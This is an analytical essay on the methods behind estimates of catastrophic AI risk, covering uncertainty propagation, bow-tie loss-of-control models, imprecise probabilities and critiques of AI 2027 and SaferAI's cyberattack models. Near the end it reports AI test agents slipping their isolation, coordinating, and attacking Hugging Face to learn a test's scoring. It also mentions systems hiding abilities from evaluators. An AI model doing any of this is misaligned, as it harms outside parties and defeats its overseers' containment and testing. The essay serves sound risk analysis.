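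The mean in the Analytica model did fall very slightly, because the model keeps each step's median fixed as it adds uncertainty, which moves the mean of a logit-normal towards 50%. A step with a median of 95% has much more room to fall than to rise, so its mean falls. With unlimited uncertainty, every step would have a mean of 50%, and the overall mean would be 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, which matches Froolow's figure only by coincidence. To add uncertainty without changing the mean risk, a modeller has to hold each step's mean fixed instead of its median.

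The model's results are easy to misread when it uses the spread of the reviewers' answers. Its builders take one of the resulting curves to mean that half of experts would put the risk below 1%, but they also report that multiplying each reviewer's own answers together gives a median of about 9%. The curve comes from fitting a distribution to each step and sampling the steps independently, so it describes combinations of opinions rather than the reviewers' conclusions.

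Users can also combine the six-step result with broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of disaster have come true. Because users choose the weights, the final figure is an explicit statement of their own opinion, not an independent estimate.

### A bow-tie with a very narrow range

A June 2026 preprint used a different model and produced a much more precise estimate. It puts the chance of losing control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its inputs come from published opinions rather than a new panel of experts.

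The model is a bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers use to show threats on the left, the event they could cause in the middle and its consequences on the right. Barriers stand on the lines between them. Here there are six threats, including AI that improves itself, AI that deceives its developers and people who misuse AI. For each threat, the preprint multiplies the chance that it arises by the chances that all its barriers fail. For AI that improves itself, the central values are

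0.15 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 1.6%

where the last three numbers are the chances that containment, limits on computing power and alignment techniques fail. Adding up the six threats gives 12.4%. The preprint then gave every input a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line from a minimum to a most likely value and falls in a straight line to a maximum, and ran 1,000 draws.

Sampling didn't lower the estimated risk, because the inputs vary little. The chance that a barrier fails typically ranges only 10 percentage points either side of its central value, whereas Froolow's respondents sometimes differed by a factor of ten or more. The model also adds six paths, so a high value on one path tends to offset a low value on another. As a result, the mean and the median are almost the same.

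The range is narrow mainly because the model draws every input independently, though the preprint takes it as a sign that its results are robust. Alignment techniques protect against three of the threats, with the same chance of failure each time. If nobody knows how well such techniques work, they could easily turn out to be weak against all three, but the model draws a new value for each threat, as if the techniques were unrelated. The formula gives 4.3% with every input at its minimum and 30% with every input at its maximum. Those are extreme cases, but in the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, changing only the chances that the six threats arise moves the result from 8.2% to 17.9%, which also goes well outside the reported range.

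The preprint also notes that its estimate of 12.8% agrees with other experts' estimates. This agreement is weak support, because many of the preprint's inputs come from the same literature. For example, it cites Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of alignment as a basis for the chance that alignment techniques fail. According to the appendix, many other inputs were inferred because no direct figure was found.

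Its claim that the consequences would probably be mild has a more serious problem. The preprint gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if humans lose control. But its formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so the 1.85 already includes the large chance that humans keep control. Without that factor, the central values give a severity of about 14, which exceeds the scale because the model adds up six consequences that can overlap. The 1.85 is therefore not evidence that safeguards would limit the damage after a loss of control.

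The 12.8% is also not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because losing control comes before a permanent catastrophe. The closest match to Carlsmith's outcome is the preprint's fifth consequence, in which humanity is marginalised, disempowered or extinct. With the central barrier values, this follows a loss of control 23% of the time, so its overall probability is about 2.9%.

### Which number should a safety threshold use?

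If a regulator sets a limit on the probability of catastrophe, it should compare that limit with the mean, because a developer could lower the median or the geometric mean just by becoming less certain. Suppose the limit is 1%. A developer relying on Carlsmith's point estimates, which give 5%, would fail. If the developer became less sure of every step, the median could fall to 0.75%, as in the Analytica model, and the developer would pass without making anything safer.

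The mean's weakness is that it depends on a few high draws. In the three-step example, the one dangerous combination accounts for 73% of the mean. In Froolow's survey, the 5% of draws with a risk of at least 50% account for more than a quarter of the mean. Those draws could reflect several well-argued opinions or one careless answer, so a regulator should ask how far the mean moves when any one expert is left out.

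A stricter rule would also require a level of confidence, for instance 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit. Developers would then have a reason to reduce their uncertainty, because a wide range would make them fail, but also a reason to report ranges that are too narrow. The bow-tie model would pass with a limit of 15%, since its 95th percentile is 14.4%, even though changing one group of its inputs raises the risk to nearly 18%. A regulator using this rule therefore has to check how the model links its inputs before accepting the range.

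## What can be done about an input that is barely constrained?

An analyst can split a barely known input into parts, put bounds on it without assuming a distribution, update it on past records, or report results separately for each value it might take. Each method can make the result depend less on the assumed shape of the distribution, though none supplies the missing knowledge. In the example model, updating on ten years without a catastrophe brings two estimates that initially differ nineteenfold into close agreement, but the agreement holds only if AI hasn't changed the rate in the meantime.

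### How a wider range takes over the mean

Suppose the experts admit that they know the number of attempts only to within a factor of 100. The 90% range then runs from 0.1 to 1,000 a year instead of from 1 to 100. The median is still 10 attempts, so the median rate is still 0.01 catastrophes a year. But σ for attempts doubles to 2.80, the three squared σ values now add up to 8.46, and the mean becomes

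0.01 × e^(8.46 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.69

The mean rose from about 0.036 catastrophes a year, or one every 27 years, to about two every three years, only because the experts are less sure.

About 93% of draws fall below the new mean. Half of it comes from the highest 18 draws in every 10,000, each with more than 47 catastrophes a year. No expert described such a world, which comes only from the lognormal's unlimited upper tail. If the analyst sets a maximum number of attempts and the computer redraws anything above it, the mean depends heavily on that maximum:

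| Maximum attempts per year | Mean rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.69 |

The median stays between 0.008 and 0.01 throughout. The mean therefore mostly reflects a choice about the tail for which nobody has evidence.

In *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (2003), Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues found that cutting off tails usually makes little difference. However, their demonstration added a bell curve to a flat distribution, while the example model multiplies its inputs. They also compared whole curves, and a mean is far more sensitive to extreme values than the rest of the curve is.

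Asking the experts for a narrower range would not solve the problem, because the wide range may reflect how uncertain they are, and experts' ranges are usually too narrow already.

### Splitting the input into parts

The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. The number of attempts could be split in a similar way (the figures are invented):

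200 capable groups × 1% that would try × 5 attempts each = 10 attempts a year

Suppose experts know the number of groups to within a factor of 3, the share that would try to within a factor of 10, and the attempts per group to within a factor of 3. If the three are independent, their product is known to within a factor of 16 rather than 100, and this narrower range lowers the mean rate from 0.69 to about 0.057.

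Ferson and colleagues warn that splitting an input helps only if people know more about the parts than about the whole. If each part were known only to within a factor of 10, the product would be known only to within a factor of 54, and the split would achieve little. The gain also depends on the parts being independent. If all three are high together or low together, the factor is 3 × 10 × 3 = 90, almost as bad as before.

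Splitting the input can also add errors. If each of the three best guesses is 50% too high, their product is about 3.4 times the true value. The list of parts may also be incomplete, and this one leaves out attacks that AI agents launch with no group behind them.

Even a successful split may only show which part of the input is poorly known. Here the share of groups that would try accounts for 69% of the remaining variance in the logarithm of attempts, and no survey of dangerous groups is likely to measure that share. Ferson and colleagues add that analysts too readily assume a quantity is lognormal because it is a product of several others. The theorem behind that assumption also requires the parts to be roughly independent and similar in spread, and the parts here are not.

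### Bounds instead of a distribution

In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) asked subscribers to a risk analysis mailing list for the product of two numbers, given only that one lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5.

About two-thirds of the 55 people who replied multiplied the ends of the ranges and answered "between 0.06 and 0.2". Almost a third wanted a probabilistic method, and most of them proposed sampling from each range with every value equally likely. Sampling gives the same limits, but it makes values near the middle much more likely than values near the ends. For example, it gives the product only a 2.6% chance of exceeding 0.18, a figure that nothing in the question supports.

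Most used interval analysis. *Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Helton, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) explains that this method assumes that a value lies within a range and nothing about where. For the example model with its original ranges, the limits are 0.00017 and 0.6, which were found earlier by multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together.

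With the wider range for attempts, the highest rate is 6. In a more complicated model, a computer has to search for the lowest and highest results. Random draws are a poor way to search because, as Gray and colleagues note, they become less likely to land near the extremes as the number of inputs grows.

Interval analysis treats the ends of each range as hard limits, but the experts gave 5th and 95th percentiles, which leave a 10% chance that the true value is outside. The results are therefore only as reliable as the assumption that the true value lies within the range.

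### Probability boxes

An analyst often knows something about a distribution, but not enough to draw a single curve. A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of bounds between which the curve must lie. If F(x) is the chance that a quantity is at or below x, the box is

lower bound(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ upper bound(x) for every x

Suppose the experts agree that the median number of attempts is 10, but can't decide whether they know it to within a factor of 10, a factor of 100 or something in between. Each possibility gives a different curve for the catastrophe rate, and the box encloses them all. The chance that the rate exceeds 0.1 is then between 8% and 21%, and the chance that it exceeds 1 is between 0.2% and 6%.

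A p-box can also allow for unknown dependence between inputs. Ferson multiplied two lognormal quantities with medians of 2 and 5. The chance that the product exceeded 14 was 6.5% if the quantities were independent, but could be anywhere from 0 to 25% if their dependence was unknown.

In *A suggestion for the quantification of precise and bounded probability*, Raices Cruz, Troffaes and Sahlin see two weaknesses in p-boxes. Analysts who build a p-box from ranges for a curve's parameters give values outside those ranges zero probability, and they discard whatever they know about which values inside are more plausible. Raices Cruz and colleagues would use p-boxes when experts state ranges directly and nobody has updated those ranges with data.

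### Imprecise probabilities

An imprecise probability represents a belief with a set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion.

The classic illustration is an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red is one third, while the chance of drawing blue is between zero and two thirds. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". A person who dislikes unknown odds can consistently hold both preferences, but no single set of probabilities can justify them, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite.

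Imprecise probabilities sometimes behave strangely when people learn something. Suppose you have no idea whether a statement is true. A friend who knows writes the statement and its denial on opposite sides of a fair coin, with the true one on the heads side. The friend paints over the heads and tails markings, so you can't tell which side is heads, and tosses the coin. It lands with the statement facing up.

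A committee member who is sure the statement is true must now be sure of heads, and one who is sure the statement is false must be sure of tails. Your probability of heads was exactly 50% before the toss, and now it ranges from 0% to 100%. The same would have happened if the denial had landed face up. Defenders reply that the toss is evidence about heads for anyone who doesn't give the statement exactly a 50% chance. That explains the calculation, but it is still odd to know in advance that any result will leave you less certain.

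### Can bounds guide a choice?

The regulator from the earlier example can pay $10 million a year to halve the chance of passing the first barrier, and each catastrophe costs $1 billion. With the interval from 0.00017 to 0.6, the programme prevents between $0.1 million and $300 million of damage a year, so the regulator can't tell from this range whether to buy it.

There are several rules for making decisions with a set of probabilities. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule allows any option that is best according to at least one member of the set, so here it allows both buying and not buying. In a thesis at the London School of Economics, Bradley examined Levi's rule, a more permissive one and some others, with climate decisions in mind, and came to "largely negative" conclusions. On this view, decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

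Tighter bounds can be enough for a decision, though. In the p-box, the mean rate is at least 0.036, so the programme prevents at least $18 million of damage a year on average, and the regulator should buy it whichever curve is right. Raices Cruz and colleagues argue that approximate probabilities may be enough for a decision and may let experts agree when they can't settle on an exact figure. The bounds help here because the experts agreed on the median, which is a strong claim about a barely known input.

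### Updating on years without an event

Bayes' rule changes the weight on each possible rate according to how well that rate predicted what happened. With a constant rate λ, the chance of no catastrophe in T years is e^(−λT), as before, so

new weight on λ ∝ old weight on λ × e^(−λT)

The chance of ten years without an event is 99% at a rate of 0.0007 a year but 25% at a rate of 0.14, so observing ten such years cuts the higher rate's weight relative to the lower one by about three-quarters. At a rate of 47, the chance is practically zero, so the draws that supplied half of the widened model's mean lose practically all their weight.

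| Range for attempts | Mean rate at first | After one quiet year | After ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 to 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.061 | 0.015 |

After ten quiet years, the choice between the two ranges hardly affects the mean. The 95th percentiles are also close, at 0.06 and 0.07. The 5th percentiles still differ by more than a factor of ten, because ten quiet years are about as likely under a low rate as under a very low one.

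Robust Bayesian analysis applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in a set. Raices Cruz and colleagues recommend it to the European Food Safety Authority, which accepts approximate probabilities but had no guidance on how to update them. They demonstrate it on people's aluminium intake from chocolate.

Evidence can't change a set of probabilities that is too wide. Suppose the true rate is either 0.14 or 0.0007 a year, and the experts put the chance of the higher one at 10% to 90%. After ten years without an event, that range becomes 3% to 69%. But a range of 0% to 100% stays the same, because it includes certainty either way, which evidence can't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley accepted it as a consequence of claiming total ignorance, and noted that evidence can still change slightly narrower sets. *Ambiguous Decisions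 in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, a summary from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, also finds problems when the opinions in the set differ as much as possible. With plenty of evidence of the same kind, people who use one distribution and people who use a set generally end up acting alike.

Evidence can similarly fail to correct a single distribution. If an analyst gives zero probability to more than 1,000 attempts a year, that probability stays at zero whatever later records contain. Updating can also give poor results when the evidence conflicts sharply with the starting opinion. Ferson and colleagues started with bell curves centred near 0 and combined them with evidence for a value of about 15. The updated curves were centred between 2.7 and 10, values that neither the starting opinion nor the evidence supported, and were generally narrower than the starting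 curves.

### Why a quiet past is weak evidence about AI

The calculation for ten quiet years assumes that the rate was the same in all ten years and stays the same afterwards. If attackers have had capable AI for only one of those years, only that year is direct evidence about the present rate. The means are then 0.029 and 0.061, so the choice of range matters again.

A modeller could instead use all ten years to estimate the rate without AI, then multiply by AI's effect. Suppose the best guess is that AI triples the rate, and experts know this to within a factor of ten. The mean multiplier is then about 8, and the mean rate is 0.016 × 8, or about 0.125. That is more than three times the original estimate, even though the record contains no events. The barely constrained input is now AI's effect, and the years before AI provide no evidence about it.

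A short period without an attack is also weak evidence if an attack takes years to prepare. And a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so the dispute over whether our existence is evidence about the origin of life applies here too.

### Reporting the result for each value

An analyst who can't defend any distribution for the number of attempts can leave that number unspecified and sample only the barriers. The last column below shows how much damage the regulator's programme would prevent.

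| Attempts per year | Mean rate | 90% range | Damage prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0014 | 0.0003 to 0.004 | $0.7 million |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.003 to 0.04 | $7 million |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.4 | $68 million |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.3 to 4 | $680 million |

As before, the programme pays for itself only above about 15 attempts a year. Experts who disagree about whether there are 100 or 1,000 attempts don't need to settle the question, because the regulator should buy the programme in either case. SaferAI similarly reports its cyberattack results with the AI system's capability fixed at one of two levels.

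A regulator can't tell from the table which row is true, and readers can pick the row that suits them. The table also grows quickly. Five disputed inputs with four values each would need 1,024 rows.

Sometimes one choice is best in every row, as programme B was in the regulator's earlier example. Engineers look for designs with this property. In a NASA test problem, Gray and colleagues had to set nine features of a control system so that it was stable, settled quickly and used little energy, although four constants were unknown and five other inputs varied by chance. They searched for designs that would remain reliable across the unknowns. They advise against fixing a design too early, since later changes can be costly.

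When no choice is best for every plausible number of attempts, a regulator can pick the one whose worst mistake is smallest. Buying the programme wastes at most $10 million a year. Not buying it could cost about $670 million a year, net of the price, if there are 1,000 attempts, so this rule favours buying. But if the highest plausible number of attempts were 20, not buying would cost less than $4 million at worst, and the rule would favour not buying. The decision depends on the top of the range, which nobody knows.

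### Does acting require a single distribution?

Under expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice, people should choose the option with the best average outcome. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), from the same encyclopedia, explains that this requires a probability for each possibility. Bayesians add that people can't avoid such numbers by declining to state them. A regulator who turns the programme down to save money, for example, is acting as if the average number of attempts were below 15.

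Chandler examines a related argument by the philosopher Adam Elga about choices made in sequence. Suppose you put the chance of rain at 10% to 90%. Someone offers you a bet that pays $15 if it stays dry and costs you $10 if it rains, then a second bet that pays $15 if it rains and costs you $10 if it stays dry. Each bet looks bad at some probability in your range, so a permissive rule lets you refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a profit of $5. One reply is that a sensible person would consider the two bets together. That seems right when both are known in advance, but it helps less when decisions arrive one at a time over many years.

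Ferson, by contrast, argues that a distribution chosen without evidence gives overconfident answers and can understate how often extreme values occur. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, argues more generally that assigning a number "cannot make up for a lack of information". The widened example model supports this view, because a regulator who acted on its mean of 0.69 would be relying largely on the upper tail of a lognormal curve.

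The regulator must either buy the programme or not, as the Bayesians say, but it can decide without one agreed distribution for every input. In both versions of the model, after ten quiet years, the programme would prevent just under $8 million of damage a year, so it isn't worth $10 million if the rate is unchanged. It is worth buying if AI has raised the rate by more than about a third on average. Someone still has to judge whether AI's effect is that large, but that is a narrower question than how many attempts there will be. The estimates for bioterrorism and computer worms were three- to sixfold increases, and if AI had a similar effect here, the regulator should buy the programme.

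## How far can the models and their forecasts be trusted?

Risk models are better at showing what follows from a set of assumptions than at giving the probability of a catastrophe. Sampling varies a model's numbers but not its structure, so a route to catastrophe that the modeller left out is missing from every draw. In one case, changing only the structure cut an estimate of AI risk by about a third. Analysts can check parts of a model against events, but they have almost no chance to test the whole model because catastrophes are rare.

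### What the draws leave out

Structural uncertainty is doubt about which steps and links a model should contain, as opposed to its numbers. The example model assumes that every attacker has to pass two barriers. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an undiscovered flaw lets one attempt in a hundred get round both. The mean rate then rises from 0.036 to about 0.063 catastrophes a year, while the median rises only from 0.01 to 0.012. Taking more draws from the original model would not reveal this effect, because every draw multiplies the same three inputs.

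Flood engineers have the same problem. They estimate how large a rare flood could be by fitting a curve to past peak flows and extending it beyond anything on record. British guidance used one family of curves in 1975 and recommended another in 1999, because the new family implied an upper limit on floods at fewer sites. *Epistemic uncertainties and natural hazard risk assessment* (Beven, Almeida and colleagues, 2016) notes that the choice of curve largely determines the upper tail and therefore the estimated risk. Some engineers simulate rainfall instead of fitting past flows, but their results then depend on the tail of the rainfall distribution.

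Beven and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis under different sets of assumptions and recording the assumptions in a "condition tree", so readers can see which ones each result depends on. This shows structural uncertainty only for structures that someone has thought of.

### A race instead of a chain

Froolow's first essay resampled 42 survey answers about Carlsmith's steps but kept the steps themselves fixed. A second essay, written for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, changed the steps. Carlsmith's chain of steps models whether a catastrophe happens, but not whether something else happens first. Froolow's revised model ends with whichever of three outcomes comes first: AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe strikes, or researchers solve alignment.

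Froolow simulated the race thousands of times, drawing dates at random from survey answers. He kept the probability of each step at its average so that only the new structure could change the result. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

It fell because using medians had hidden a disagreement about timing. The median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that uses only those medians, the solution therefore always arrives a few years too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected a solution before a catastrophe, and sampling gives their answers some weight.

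Adding events that could happen before an AI catastrophe can only lower the chance that the catastrophe comes first, so the estimate of AI risk was bound to fall. Froolow also assumed that a solution to alignment would arrive in one step and reduce the risk to zero, which is optimistic. Much of the probability removed from AI catastrophe went to other disasters, such as nuclear war or a permanent totalitarian government, so the total danger fell by less than the figure for AI suggests.

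Froolow doesn't claim that the second model is better for every purpose. For example, that model would mislead if progress on alignment depended mainly on money or expertise instead of time. The essay gives good evidence that a model's structure can matter as much as the numbers put into it, but much weaker evidence that 6.7% is correct.

### Other routes to catastrophe

Another structural objection would raise the estimate. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires all six steps. But Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that catastrophe is the default and that several things have to go right to prevent it. A critic of Froolow's first essay similarly objected that a model requiring every step gives very biased results compared with a wider range of models.

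Multiplying the steps is not a mistake in itself, since each estimate assumes that the earlier steps happened. The trouble starts when a catastrophe can happen without one of them. Carlsmith's third step, for instance, says that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive. A careless company might release a misaligned system even if an aligned one were easy to build. If the chain has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and two other independent routes have 5% each, the total is

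1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Froolow accepted that the overall risk of something going badly wrong with AI was substantially higher than 1.6%, and agreed that two of the essay's claims were too strong. But the essay was about one kind of catastrophe, in which AI escapes control. Froolow thought a model with more routes might even lower that risk, for example if it made deliberate misuse more likely. The critic answered that the objection had always been about loss of control.

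The critic's argument is stronger than Froolow's. Extra routes to losing control can only make it more likely, unless some other disaster happens first, and Froolow didn't estimate how often that would happen. But the critic gave no numbers for the extra routes, so the objection shows the direction of the error but not its size.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, list three ways it can fail: a flaw in the underlying theory, a flaw in how the model represents the problem, or a mistake in the arithmetic. The full probability has two parts:

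P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analysis has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 20% if it did. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% to the total risk, regardless of the model's estimate.

| Risk according to the model | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
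|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.0001% | 1% |

Allowing for the possibility that the model is wrong hardly changes a high risk estimate, but it makes a very low one almost irrelevant. In that case, a more precise calculation would not help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Before physicists switched it on, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists published no probability for such a disaster, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference.

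If one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and a flawed one leaves a one in a million chance of disaster, the risk is about 10⁻⁹, which is still tiny but 10³¹ times the stated figure. The one in a million is also a guess, since finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't show that the danger is real. A second argument that relies on different assumptions would help more than a better calculation. If each argument had an independent one in a thousand chance of failing, both would fail in only one case in a million.

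Estimates of AI risk are seldom so low that the chance of the model being wrong is much larger than the estimate itself. A developer who claimed a risk of one in a million, however, would need to show why the model was that unlikely to be wrong.

### The curve behind AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario in story form by a group called AI Futures, which supported it with a simulation of when AI would surpass the best human programmers. One version of the simulation extends a trend in time horizons, a measure from the testing organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Forecasters supplied ranges for inputs such as how fast the horizon doubles and how long it must become before AI surpasses the best programmers, and the simulation sampled from those ranges.

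The growth curve is part of the structure. With exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. The simulation also allowed for "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 5 months, n doublings take

5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

| Doublings needed | Increase in time horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
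| 5 | 32-fold | 25 months | 20 months |
| 10 | About 1,000-fold | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | About a million-fold | 100 months | 44 months |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 50 months |

If two forecasters disagree a thousandfold about the required horizon, their predicted dates would be 50 months apart on the first curve but only 11 months apart on the second. The second curve reaches any required horizon, however long, within 50 months. That limit depends on how long the first doubling takes, and would rise to 60 months if the first doubling took 6 months.

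In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, one of the main objections by the computational physicist titotal (2025) is that AI Futures had too little justification for this curve, either in theory or in past data. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that largely agrees, reports that its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when experimenting with the code. One argument for the curve is that a system that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. This suggests that if such a system is possible, growth must speed up at some point, but it doesn't show that growth has begun to do so or that 10% is the right figure.

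AI Futures replied that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let others see and criticise the reasoning. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also defends the group, arguing that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. Another reader denied that a poor model is always better than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake America's.

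The group revised the simulation on 8 June 2025, before the critique appeared. titotal thought the revision addressed some of the objections but that most still applied. In December 2025 AI Futures published a new model, which put the full automation of coding several years later than the old one. Rebuilding a model can therefore move a group's forecast by years, and the spread of draws from either version would not show that uncertainty.

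Later data haven't shown which side is right. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months over 2019–2025. In their April 2026 update, AI Futures' Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague estimated 4 to 4.5 months. Growth has clearly sped up, but a single change to a faster steady rate would explain that as well as continuous acceleration would, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A forecaster could therefore report the results for each curve separately.

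### An attacker the models left out

SaferAI modelled nine of the 560 possible cyberattack scenarios that come from combining its categories of attacker, target and method. Within each of those nine, it also left out some ways an attack could succeed.

Modellers can allow for unknown routes within a scenario with a "leak" term, the chance that an attack succeeds by a route the model doesn't include. If two known routes succeed with chances p₁ and p₂, the total is

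1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

A leak of 10% raises the total probability from 75% to 77.5% when two routes each have a probability of 50%, but from 2% to about 12% when each has a probability of 1%. Leaks therefore matter most where the known routes are well defended. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak term is important but set it to zero for simplicity.

Murray and colleagues also favoured attacks that were already common when they chose scenarios. Experts had suggested that AI might bring new attackers, targets and methods, such as an AI agent that uses an AI worm against self-driving cars. Murray and colleagues thought such scenarios were probably "a fairly small part" of the risk over the next 12 months. Their method is also poorly suited to these scenarios, because it measures uplift relative to the risk without AI, which may be zero for an attack that has never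 happened.

About seven months later, in July 2026, AI agents did attack a company. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

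The incident is strong evidence about how often such attacks happen. If an analyst had considered rates of one attack a century and one attack a year equally likely, one attack in a year would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 97%. It is no longer reasonable to set the frequency of attacks by AI agents at zero.

A single incident is much weaker evidence about expected losses, which also depend on the average damage per attack. Suppose the nine modelled kinds of attack cost $100 billion a year and incidents with rogue agents cost $10 million each. Then 100 such incidents a year would add only 1%, and SaferAI's judgement would be right. But if one incident in a thousand cost $1 trillion, the same 100 incidents would on average cost about as much as all the modelled attacks together. Observing one incident isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

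The attack also doesn't fit SaferAI's formula, because the 700 agents could count as one attacker or as 700. Knowing criminals' costs, profits or fear of the police wouldn't help much in estimating how often agents attack in order to understand a test. A modeller would have to start from different quantities, such as how many agents companies run and how often their containment fails.

Other omissions, such as defenders' responses and AI safeguards, make SaferAI's estimates too high. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers obtain unrestricted access, which would lower the estimates as safeguards improve. But the models also use test scores without adjusting for the chance that they understate a system's abilities. If testers failed to bring out a system's full abilities, or the system hid them, all nine estimates would be too low. Murray and colleagues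 expect that this possibility, if included, would matter more than any other parameter. It is therefore hard to say whether the total estimate is too high or too low.

### How past forecasts have done

Experts' forecasts of AI progress have often been too cautious. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an average 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave it an average of 2.3%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

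Underestimating the speed of AI progress matters more for some risk models than for others. A forecast of when AI will become dangerous depends directly on that speed. SaferAI instead estimates what would happen if AI reached a given level, so underestimating the speed wouldn't by itself make its estimates wrong. Experts who underestimate progress on tests also don't necessarily underestimate harm, because they could overestimate how well criminals would use a capable system.

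Nuclear power has a much longer record. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have operated for about 20,000 years in total, so the estimate implies roughly one melted core. Five cores melted in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If meltdowns were independent and happened at the study's rate, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%.

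However, three of the five core melts happened at Fukushima after the same tsunami. Counting accidents instead of cores gives three, and the chance of at least three is about 8%. The study examined two American plants, and Chernobyl's design was very different from theirs. The record suggests that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors, but it doesn't prove that the study was wrong about the plants it examined.

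### Why a rare catastrophe can't test a model

Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help an analyst tell whether the rate is one a century, the example model's median, or three times as high. The chance of ten such years is 90% at the lower rate and 74% at the higher one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one a century, an analyst would need about 300 years without a catastrophe, with attackers and defences unchanged throughout.

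A single catastrophe wouldn't settle which rate is correct either. It would triple the odds in favour of the higher rate, but someone who believed the lower one could reasonably call it bad luck. There is also no set of comparable cases for an event that could permanently end human control, whereas nuclear engineers had hundreds of similar reactors operating at once.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions that had resolved showed no clear relationship with their estimates of existential risk, so choosing the most accurate forecasters would not have settled whether the high or the low estimates were right.

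### Checking the parts

Some steps of a catastrophe happen often enough to observe. One of SaferAI's models predicts that each ransomware gang will carry out many more attacks that combine encryption with data theft once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. They also want to publish predictions before researchers run trials that compare people's performance with and without AI.

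These are good tests because a model can fail them. In practice, their results are harder to interpret because AI systems and criminals' habits change at the same time, so if attacks increased, an analyst would still have to show that AI was the cause. A model could also get every common step right but be wrong about how the steps combine in a rare disaster.

Consistency is easier to check. When SaferAI's simulated experts estimated uplift from the same AI systems' scores on two different tests, the two estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, and here the same language model made both estimates.

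The inflated ransomware estimate mentioned earlier was one of three false values that SaferAI planted to test whether its human review would catch bad inputs. SaferAI also rewrote the reasons given for these values to support them. It warned the cybersecurity expert, who had twelve probabilities to review, that the model might contain false values, but didn't tell him which ones or how many.

| Step | SaferAI's best guess | False value | Reviewer's response |
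|---|---|---|---|
| Run code on the company's machines | 50% | 85% | A little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gain greater control of a machine | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collect files to steal | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

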